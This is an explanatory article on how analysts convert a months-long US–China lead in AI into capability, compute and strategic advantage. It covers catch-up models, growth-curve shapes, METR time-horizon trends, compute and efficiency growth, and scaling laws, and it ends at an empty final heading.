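# Estimating what a short lead in AI development is worth from compute and capability trends

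## What a lead in AI is and how trends are used to size it

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one developer or country is ahead of another in what its systems can do. Officials and company executives usually state leads in months. To judge what a lead is worth, analysts combine it with trends in the computing power behind AI systems, the systems' test scores and, in some arguments, the long-run growth of technology and the economy. They then estimate how much more capable the leader's systems are and whether the difference would matter in business or in a conflict between states.

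In June 2026, David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur and President Trump's former "AI czar", made a typical claim about the US lead. He told a television host that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He did not say what the figure measured or how he arrived at it. He was arguing against creating an agency that would approve AI models the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

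A year earlier, Sacks had put China only three to six months behind. The White House then clarified that he meant AI models and that Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind, according to a Reuters report repeated in TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. That same month, in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, Sacks put the American chip designer Nvidia one and a half to two years ahead of its Chinese rival Huawei. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on what one compares. The fact-checking outlet PolitiFact concluded in January 2026 that the United States led in chips, that China was a formidable competitor in workforce and electricity supply, and that the two were level by some measures.

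Sacks's figure for models grew by three months in a year. The American lead may have grown, or he may have had different models or tests in mind the second time. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* compared his newer figure with Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Sullivan warned against sacrificing safety to stay ahead, while Sacks had used a similar number to argue against regulation.

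All this suggests that prominent people in both American parties think the lead is short. It does not establish how far apart the systems are in ability, how long China would need to catch up, or what the United States could do with its lead.

### Four quantities behind one number

The **calendar lag** is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The **capability gap** is the difference between their abilities at one date, measured on some scale. The **catch-up time** is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates these three in an economic model of two rival countries that might agree to pause AI development. A fourth quantity, the **advantage**, is what the gap allows the leader to do that the follower cannot match or prevent.

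Suppose the leader gains one point a month on an index of ability and stands at 100 today, while the follower stands at 94. The capability gap is six points, and the calendar lag is six months because the leader passed 94 six months ago. If the leader stopped now and the follower gained a point a month entirely through its own research, the follower would catch up in six months. The gap, the lag and the catch-up time are all six, so they are easy to confuse.

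Now suppose instead that the follower gains only 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 points from diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge and methods. While the leader keeps moving, an observer would notice no difference, because the follower still gains a point a month and stays six points behind. But when the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy each month, and its pace falls towards 0.2 points a month. After six months it is still almost two points behind, and it catches up only after about twelve.

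Gan gives the formula for this case. If G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the follower's own monthly progress and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

With G = 6, a = 0.2 and δ = 0.8/6, or about 0.133, T is 12.1 months.

The table adds a third follower, in a field where everyone moves twice as fast. All three followers are six months behind. The last column is for a hypothetical useful task, such as finding flaws in well-defended software, that requires 90 points of ability.

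| Follower | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Catch-up time | Who can do the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 point a month from its own research | 100 | 94 | 6 points | 6 months | Both |
| Gains 0.2 points from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion | 100 | 94 | 6 points | About 12 months | Both |
| Gains 2 points a month from its own research | 100 | 88 | 12 points | 6 months | Leader only |

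In his main worked case, Gan takes a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He calculates that for both figures to hold, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress must come from learning from the leader. That share is therefore derived from an assumed catch-up time, not measured. It is also sensitive to the lag. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the share is 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag.

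The model is more useful for showing how catch-up time can change while the lag stays the same. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would still be six months behind, but it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Catch-up time can also shrink while the capability gap stays constant. If both countries agree to stop improving their models but keep installing chips, a follower that breaks the agreement at the start needs 12 months to catch up. That falls to 8.6 months if it breaks the agreement after one year and 5.7 months after two.

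Advantage is harder to define, because it depends on what the two sides are competing for. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower continues and overtakes it. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is ahead. If all that matters is reaching that level first, the follower gained nothing by overtaking, but it may have gained a great deal if it could have used its temporary superiority.

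### Compute, doubling times and benchmarks

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Developers can raise training compute with more chips, better chips or longer training runs. Analysts like this measure because they can estimate it from hardware without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

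A **doubling time** is the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. Gan assumes that a developer's installed computing capacity doubles every six months, and so quadruples in a year. A quantity with a doubling time of D months grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in L months. With a six-month doubling time, Sacks's "six to nine months" would correspond to 2 to 2.8 times as much compute. Twice the compute does not produce a model that is twice as good. In Gan's model, a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its pace of progress at a given level of ability.

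Charts of such trends usually have a **logarithmic scale**, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend. Two developers on the same trend, one six months behind the other, appear as parallel lines, even though the difference between them grows in ordinary units. If the leader has 2 units and the follower has 1, then one doubling later they have 4 and 2. The difference has grown from 1 unit to 2, while the ratio has stayed the same. A reader of the chart has to decide whether the difference or the ratio matters for their question.

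A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is a gap in scores, and it does not convert directly into months. It may have narrowed because the Chinese systems have almost caught up, or because both countries' systems score near the top of a test that has no harder questions to separate them. To get a calendar lag from benchmark results, an analyst has to look up when the leader's models first reached the follower's current score.

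### From a short lag to a large advantage

With these terms, the argument that a short lead is valuable comes down to four premises. Each can fail in its own way.

1. *The follower is L months behind.* This is false if the follower has stronger models than it has shown, a possibility that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, raised with Axios about China.
2. *Progress runs at a rate g, so L months equal a gap of a certain size* (g × L, if the rate is steady). This is false if progress speeds up or slows down, or if the scale does not track the abilities that matter.
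3. *The follower does not close the distance early.* This is false if the follower can copy quickly, for instance by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.
4. *A gap of that size confers an advantage.* This is false if success depends more on how widely a country uses AI than on who has the best model, which is how JPMorganChase describes China's bet.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole argument only about a 41 percent chance. The premises also interact. Fast progress makes a lead look more valuable because it turns a given lag into a larger gap, but it may also help erode the lead because a larger gap leaves the follower more to copy.

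Abiri, a law professor, attacks the version of this argument that opponents of AI regulation use. He calls the belief that the follower will stay behind the "durable lead assumption", and replies that AI capabilities spread so fast that gaps close within months. This is a serious objection to anyone who expects a permanent lead, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the leader could do something important within those months. Abiri also points out that Sacks's conclusion depends on regulation slowing a country enough to matter, and argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. If he is right, a country with a short but valuable lead could lose nothing by regulating.

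### Who relies on such estimates

Governments use estimates of leads when they set export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which aim to limit the follower's computing power. In Gan's model, limiting compute can greatly increase catch-up time (12 months, against 4.4 with equal compute) before it changes the calendar lag, so an official who watches only the lag could conclude that the controls do nothing. Followers can also catch up by copying. In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic called for tighter controls, saying that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

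A lag can also serve as warning time. Sacks predicted that Chinese models could have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. By that estimate, network defenders have about six months to fix the weaknesses that the best American models can already find.

Developers need to estimate their lead to decide whether they can slow down. Anthropic's written policy now reflects this. The earlier version committed the company to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February of that year, replaced this commitment with plans that depend partly on competitors. The company reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the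 pace.

The new clause on leads applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The clause doesn't define "significant" in months. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the clause applies, which is unsurprising because rivals reveal little about unreleased models. A company deciding how long it can pause needs to estimate how long its rivals would take to catch up, which could be more or less than six months even if they are now six months behind.

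Even the condition that the model be "highly capable" depends on a trend. In February, Anthropic defined a highly capable model as one that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has the same clause on leads but a narrower threshold. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Since April, the policy has also stated that the company may pause in situations the clause does not cover.

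In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development itself infeasible and undesirable, and argued for a slower pace together with continued export controls. A pause in releases makes leads harder to measure. If a company keeps improving models it doesn't release, its rivals will seem to be catching up when outsiders compare public models, even if they aren't.

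## How the shape of growth sets the value of a lag

The second premise of the argument for a short lead converts a lag in months into a gap in capability. If progress speeds up or slows down, the same lag is worth more at some dates than at others. If the leader's capability at time t is C(t), a follower on the same path but L months behind has capability C(t − L). The difference between these two values and their ratio can move in opposite directions over time.

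### Four curves and a six-month lag

**Linear growth** adds the same amount every month, so C = bt, where b is the monthly gain. The difference between the leader's score and the follower's is always bL. The ratio of the two scores is t/(t − L), which falls towards 1 as both rise.

**Exponential growth** multiplies capability by the same factor every month, so C = C₀ × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. For a lag of L, the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's is 2^(L/d), the same formula as for compute, and it stays constant over time. With a doubling time of four months, a six-month lag contains one and a half doublings, so the ratio is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The difference between the two levels is always about 65 percent of the leader's level, so it also doubles every four months.

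**Logistic growth** follows an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K:

C = K/(1 + x), where x = 2^(−(t − m)/d).

Here m is the midpoint, when capability reaches half the ceiling, and d is the doubling time long before the midpoint. The ratio is (1 + 2^(L/d) × x)/(1 + x). Early on, x is very large and the ratio is close to 2^(L/d), as it is under exponential growth. Later, x shrinks towards zero and the ratio falls towards 1. With the same four-month doubling time, the ratio for a six-month lag is 2.8 at two years before the midpoint, 1.9 at the midpoint and 1.2 a year after it.

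**Hyperbolic growth** is a form of superexponential growth, in which the doubling time itself shrinks. The formula is C = k/(T − t), where k is a constant and T is a date at which the curve goes to infinity. Capability doubles whenever the time left until T halves. The ratio is

(T − t + L)/(T − t) = 1 + L/(T − t).

A six-month lag is worth a factor of 1.1 five years before T, a factor of 2 six months before T, and a factor of 11 about 18 days before T.

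| Curve | Leader and follower, earlier | Ratio | Leader and follower, later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 point a month | After 1 year: 12 and 6 | 2 | After 10 years: 120 and 114 | 1.05 |
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | At the start: 100 and 35 | 2.8 | After 1 year: 800 and 283 | 2.8 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100 | 2 years before midpoint: 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.8 | 2 years after midpoint: 98.5 and 95.8 | 1.03 |
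| Hyperbolic | 5 years before T: 1 and 0.9 | 1.1 | 18 days before T: 100 and 9 | 11 |

No real quantity can follow a hyperbola all the way to T, but some people think growth could follow one for a while. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* gives one reason, which is that as the world economy gets larger, it has more capacity to innovate and so may double faster.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the idea to national economies. If each country's output follows Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output, the ratio of the larger economy to the smaller keeps growing. This is the hyperbola above with T = 1/(kY₀), so a country that starts out larger is further along the same curve. If k is 0.01 a year, two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1 reach infinite output after 50 and 100 years. The larger starts at twice the size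 of the smaller, and is three times its size after 25 years and eleven times after 45. This version leaves out trade and the copying of technology, and Forethought finds copying a fairly convincing objection to the whole argument.

Anyone who expects hyperbolic growth to make a short lead overwhelming also needs to know T. A forecaster who believes T is six months away will value a six-month lag at a factor of 2. If T is two and a half years away, the same lag is worth a factor of 1.2.

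### How errors in the doubling time carry over

If capability grows exponentially, the gap between leader and follower depends on the lag and the doubling time. The most widely cited doubling times for AI capability come from METR, a research nonprofit that estimates each model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times, each fitted to a different period (METR, 2026). The table shows what each implies about a lag.

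| Models included | Doubling time | 6-month lag | 9-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9x | 2.6x | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6x | 4.3x | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.2x | 8.5x | 17x |

Sacks's "six to nine months" could therefore mean that the best American models handle tasks from 1.9 to 8.5 times as long as the best Chinese ones. That range reflects only the choice of period and the width of his estimate.

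The doubling time d is in the exponent, so an error in it matters more for a longer lag L. For small errors, the percentage error in the ratio is about 0.69 × L/d times the percentage error in d. With a doubling time of 131 days, a 10 percent error in d changes the ratio by about 10 percent for a six-month lag and about 19 percent for a one-year lag.

Each doubling time is also uncertain. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the figure since 2023, which makes six months worth between 2.2x and 3.3x. It gives no interval for the 89-day figure, which rests on the least data. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's previous set of tasks, which would have made six months worth 3.2x. METR thinks the new set is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

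Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, and those of earlier models by less. A 20 percent cut to the leader's horizon alone would reduce a gap of 2.6x to 2.1x. METR also warned that its results were growing more sensitive to modelling choices, because the best models could now do most of its tasks.

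Using the most recent doubling time is reasonable if progress really has accelerated, because a lead today depends on progress today. But an exponential has the same doubling time in every period, so anyone who picks the 89-day figure for this reason is assuming that no single exponential describes the whole record. They then have to say whether the doubling time will stay at 89 days, keep falling or go back up.

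### Why "large" depends on the scale

If the time horizon doubles every four months, its logarithm to base 2 rises by one point every four months. A six-month lag is then always a factor of 2.8 in the time horizon and 1.5 points in its logarithm. From the same test results, one analyst can report exponential growth in the time horizon and another can report linear growth in its logarithm.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, took the logarithm of METR's horizons in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) to put progress on a roughly linear scale. For the same study, Epoch built an index of mathematical ability and set its units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150. It chose these numbers to match its main index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5's score is 1.15 times Sonnet's, but it would have been 1.67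 times Sonnet's if Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, even with the same test answers.

Temperature works the same way. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But differences on such a scale can be compared with each other. A ten-point lead on Epoch's mathematics index is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and it would still be half if Epoch changed the index's zero point and unit.

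The same multiple in time horizon can be a small step from one starting point and a big one from another, even though minutes have a true zero and it is meaningful to call one model's horizon three times another's. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes a person doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

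If a leader has a 15-minute horizon and a follower has a 4-minute one, the ratio of almost four exaggerates the lead. Nguyen and Fithian found that two such systems have similar chances of success on tasks of every length they examined. Most frontier models now have horizons longer than this range, but they warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again on tasks longer than METR's current ones, which run up to about 30 hours. They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

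A ratio is most informative when it measures something close to what the reader wants to know. A company that wants to hand week-long programming jobs to AI may care about a ratio of time horizons. A government worried about attacks on its networks needs to know whether the leader's models can break into systems that the follower's cannot, and a factor of 2.8 in task length doesn't show that.

### Does the lead stay fixed in months or in knowledge?

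The four derivations assumed that the follower stays L months behind even if the pace of progress changes. The follower could instead stay behind by a fixed amount of knowledge.

Suppose again that the leader is at 100 points and the follower at 94, and each gains a point a month. Then both get something on the same day that doubles their speed, such as a research tool that anyone can buy. Each now gains two points a month. The gap stays at six points, but the follower needs three months instead of six to reach the leader's current score, so the lag halves.

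If the speedup comes from something each developer gets only on reaching 100 points, such as a model good enough to help with its own research, the leader speeds up first. The follower takes six more months to reach 100, and by then the leader is at 112. The lag is still six months, but the gap has doubled to 12 points. On an exponential with a four-month doubling time, the same change would raise the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's from 2.8 to 8.

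The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo overlooked this distinction in a 2019 argument. He reasoned that a 30-year lead might have been enough for world domination during the Industrial Revolution, so if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so he thought one could plausibly last for the few years required.

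*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws the last step of the original argument. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals.) That step confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

Kokotajlo compares rival projects that learn only from their own discoveries to two identical cars that speed up one after the other on a motorway slip road. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He then supposes that the leader makes 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The lead then grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time. Keeping a three-year lead while progress becomes ten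 times faster would therefore be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

This weakens the original argument, but how much depends on where the advantage comes from. One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that he knew of no data to settle it. If it does, a leader 90 ideas ahead has the same advantage when those ideas represent three months of research instead of three years, though its rivals will have them sooner. Another commenter pointed out that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as research, which would make ideas easier to keep secret. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would be enough.

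### Why early data fit several curves

The shape of growth is hard to identify from data while growth is still fast. The table shows three curves that all start at 1 and reach 4 after eight months. The logistic has a ceiling of 8, so it is at its midpoint in month 8. The hyperbola goes to infinity in month 10.7.

| Month | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
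| 2 | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 3.05 | 2.83 | 2.29 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 5.66 | 16.00 |

Up to month 8, the logistic stays within 10 percent of the exponential and the hyperbola within about 20 percent. Measurements of AI capability are much less precise than that. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. In month 8, a six-month lag is worth 2.7x on the logistic, 2.8x on the exponential and 3.3x on the hyperbola. In month 10, those values are 2.3x, 2.8x and 10x.

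A longer record helps to distinguish an exponential from a hyperbola, because a hyperbola bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. It helps much less in ruling out an S-curve. As *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains, growth on a logistic curve equals a constant times the current level times (1 − level/ceiling). While the level is far below the ceiling, the last factor is almost exactly 1, so the data can be used to estimate the growth rate but barely constrain the ceiling. The paper also describes S-curves that are purely exponential up to half their ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the early phase of such a curve would not reveal where growth ends.

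Forecasters who fit an S-curve anyway tend to put its midpoint too close to the present and its ceiling too close to twice the current level, so growth always seems about to slow. For example, a July 2020 paper that Sandberg and colleagues cite used a logistic model to predict about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

They also tested the method on a curve whose ceiling they knew. They took five noisy readings from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 if they supplied the true growth rate. Both averages are close to 1, but they warn that any single estimate is far less certain. They had also set the program to assume that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2. That range is centred on the right answer, and no forecaster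 of AI has a range like that to start from.

The same problem affects a dispute over METR's data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its midpoint on 6 June 2025. Their curve fits far better than METR's exponential when errors are measured in minutes, but METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of minutes. A 30-minute error on a recent model is larger in minutes than an estimate that doubles GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes, but smaller on the logarithmic scale. The choice of scale therefore partly determines which curve fits better, and Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair.

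Their midpoint also falls within six months of their newest model, which is where Sandberg and colleagues would expect a misleading fit to put it. METR's original figures were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. A midpoint between them implies a ceiling of roughly 190 to 280 minutes. The simple S-curve now looks wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 soon scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, though with a very wide interval, and METR's chart still showed an exponential increase when Nguyen and Fithian recalculated it up to Claude Mythos in May 2026.

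Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for "reasoning", the training of models to work through a problem step by step before answering. When one technology levels off, a newer one can keep the total growing, so a series of S-curves can look like an exponential until the breakthroughs stop. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so it cannot be tested with data that end in May.

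Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, by fitting each to earlier models and checking its predictions for later ones. On three of four measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, progress since 2023 had been faster than a single straight line predicted. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best.

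Epoch's result supports a recent acceleration but doesn't show whether it was a one-off change or the start of continuing acceleration. If it was a one-off, a six-month lag in time horizon now corresponds to a higher ratio than before, and that ratio will stay constant. If the acceleration continues, the ratio will keep rising. Sandberg and colleagues recommend using knowledge of what drives the growth, since the early data cannot provide it. For Ge and colleagues, the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, which they leave to people who know the technology.

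## Projecting from compute, hardware and scaling laws

Many attempts to estimate the size of a lead start from training compute. Analysts multiply growth in spending by growth in hardware performance per dollar to get growth in training compute. They multiply this by growth in **algorithmic efficiency**, which measures how much less compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance as methods improve. The product is growth in **effective compute**. Finally, they use a **scaling law**, a formula fitted to many training runs, to convert effective compute into a model's prediction error.

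### From spending to training compute

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put growth in the cost of training frontier models at 3.5x a year and growth in AI chips' performance per dollar at 1.49x a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x annual growth in training compute, close to the 5x that Epoch AI finds for frontier language models since 2020. At 5x a year, a six-month lead is worth a factor of √5, or about 2.2, in training compute. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x a year gives a range of 2.0x to 2.4x.

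Most of this growth comes from spending. Chips alone improve at a pace close to Moore's law, under which chipmakers fit twice as many transistors on a chip roughly every two years (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*). Epoch's figure instead tracks computing performance per dollar, which doubles every 1.7 years. If all developers had fixed budgets, a six-month lag on Epoch's trend would mean only a 1.2x difference in compute.

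Hardware also improves in spurts. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the performance an average dollar bought grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Six months of hardware progress therefore multiplied performance per dollar by 1.03 in the first period and by about 1.4 in the second.

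A follower that cannot buy the leader's chips may be further behind than its lag suggests. Epoch estimates that in the third quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought about seven times as much performance as a dollar spent on the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. But Epoch uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, and its prices are especially uncertain for restricted markets.

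More and better chips don't explain all the growth in training compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or about 2.5x a year. The remaining factor of two a year must have come from other sources, such as longer training runs, which developers cannot lengthen indefinitely.

Training compute also leaves out a lot of research. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of what developers spend on compute for research and development. A follower could therefore match the leader's largest training run but be able to test far fewer ideas.

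### From training compute to effective compute

If a new method needs a third of the compute to reach the same result, a developer that adopts it gets three times as much effective compute from the same chips. With training compute growing 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. A six-month lead is then worth a factor of √15, or about 3.9, in effective compute.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes the 3x figure from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates: a halving of the required compute every eight months (2.8x a year), a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and about 3x from a study of open models' prices.

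A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by k gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year. With 6x in place of 3x, a six-month lag is worth 5.5x.

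The uncertainty is very large, with Ho and colleagues' full range running from 1x a year, or no progress, to 50x. They get about 4x if they use only Llama 2 to estimate k and about 20x if they use only Llama 3.1. They distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate rose to 9x when they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x from an older study.

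It may also be wrong to treat compute and efficiency as separate factors. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. These components accounted for less than a tenfold gain. With other innovations from the literature, the total gain for small models was still under a hundredfold.

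They found that the largest improvement, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, raises efficiency more at larger scale. In their experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a moderate error target and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. They estimate that this switch and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. But their models had at most 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the estimate depends on a long extrapolation.

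If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a follower with much less compute than the leader benefits less from the same methods, so the gap in effective compute is larger than the gap in chips. Their result also suggests that efficiency gains would slow if compute growth slowed.

### From effective compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its prediction error, called the **loss**, is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss falls by a steady percentage each time model size, data or compute doubles, as long as the other inputs don't hold it back. Doubling model size, measured in parameters, cut the loss by about 5 percent. The paper reported no sign of this trend ending,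 but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text and did better on a wide range of tests.

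Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from a model's limited size, and the third is from a limited number of training tokens. The last two terms together are the **reducible error**.

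*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original Chinchilla paper and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published values worse. The old constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones agree with the 20 that Chinchilla used. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

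Training takes about C = 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to learn from less text. To find the best balance, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α + β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α + β)). Substituting these into the formula shows that both reducible terms shrink at the same rate:

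L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β) = 0.178.

When compute grows 15x a year, a six-month lead gives 3.9 times the compute. This lowers reducible error by only about a fifth (3.9^(−0.178) = 0.79). Halving the error would take 49 times the compute, or about 17 months of growth at the same rate.

The table applies the same formula to the range of efficiency estimates, with training compute growing 5x a year. It treats a gain in efficiency as extra compute, which is only an approximation because better methods could also change the exponents.

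| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute from a 6-month lead | Fall in reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (no gain) | 2.2x | 13% |
| 3x | 3.9x | 21% |
| 6x | 5.5x | 26% |
| 9x | 6.7x | 29% |
| 50x | 16x | 39% |

The formula's recommended balance between model size and training data has held up better than its long-range predictions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much the recommendation depended on details of the original analysis and confirmed it. But in *Skaling* (2026), a revised formula usually predicted unseen training runs more accurately than the original, whose error on the most distant runs was about six times as large in one comparison. Today's frontier models are much further from Hoffmann and colleagues' data, since the largest model in their fit had about 16 billion parameters.

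### Does lower error mean more ability?

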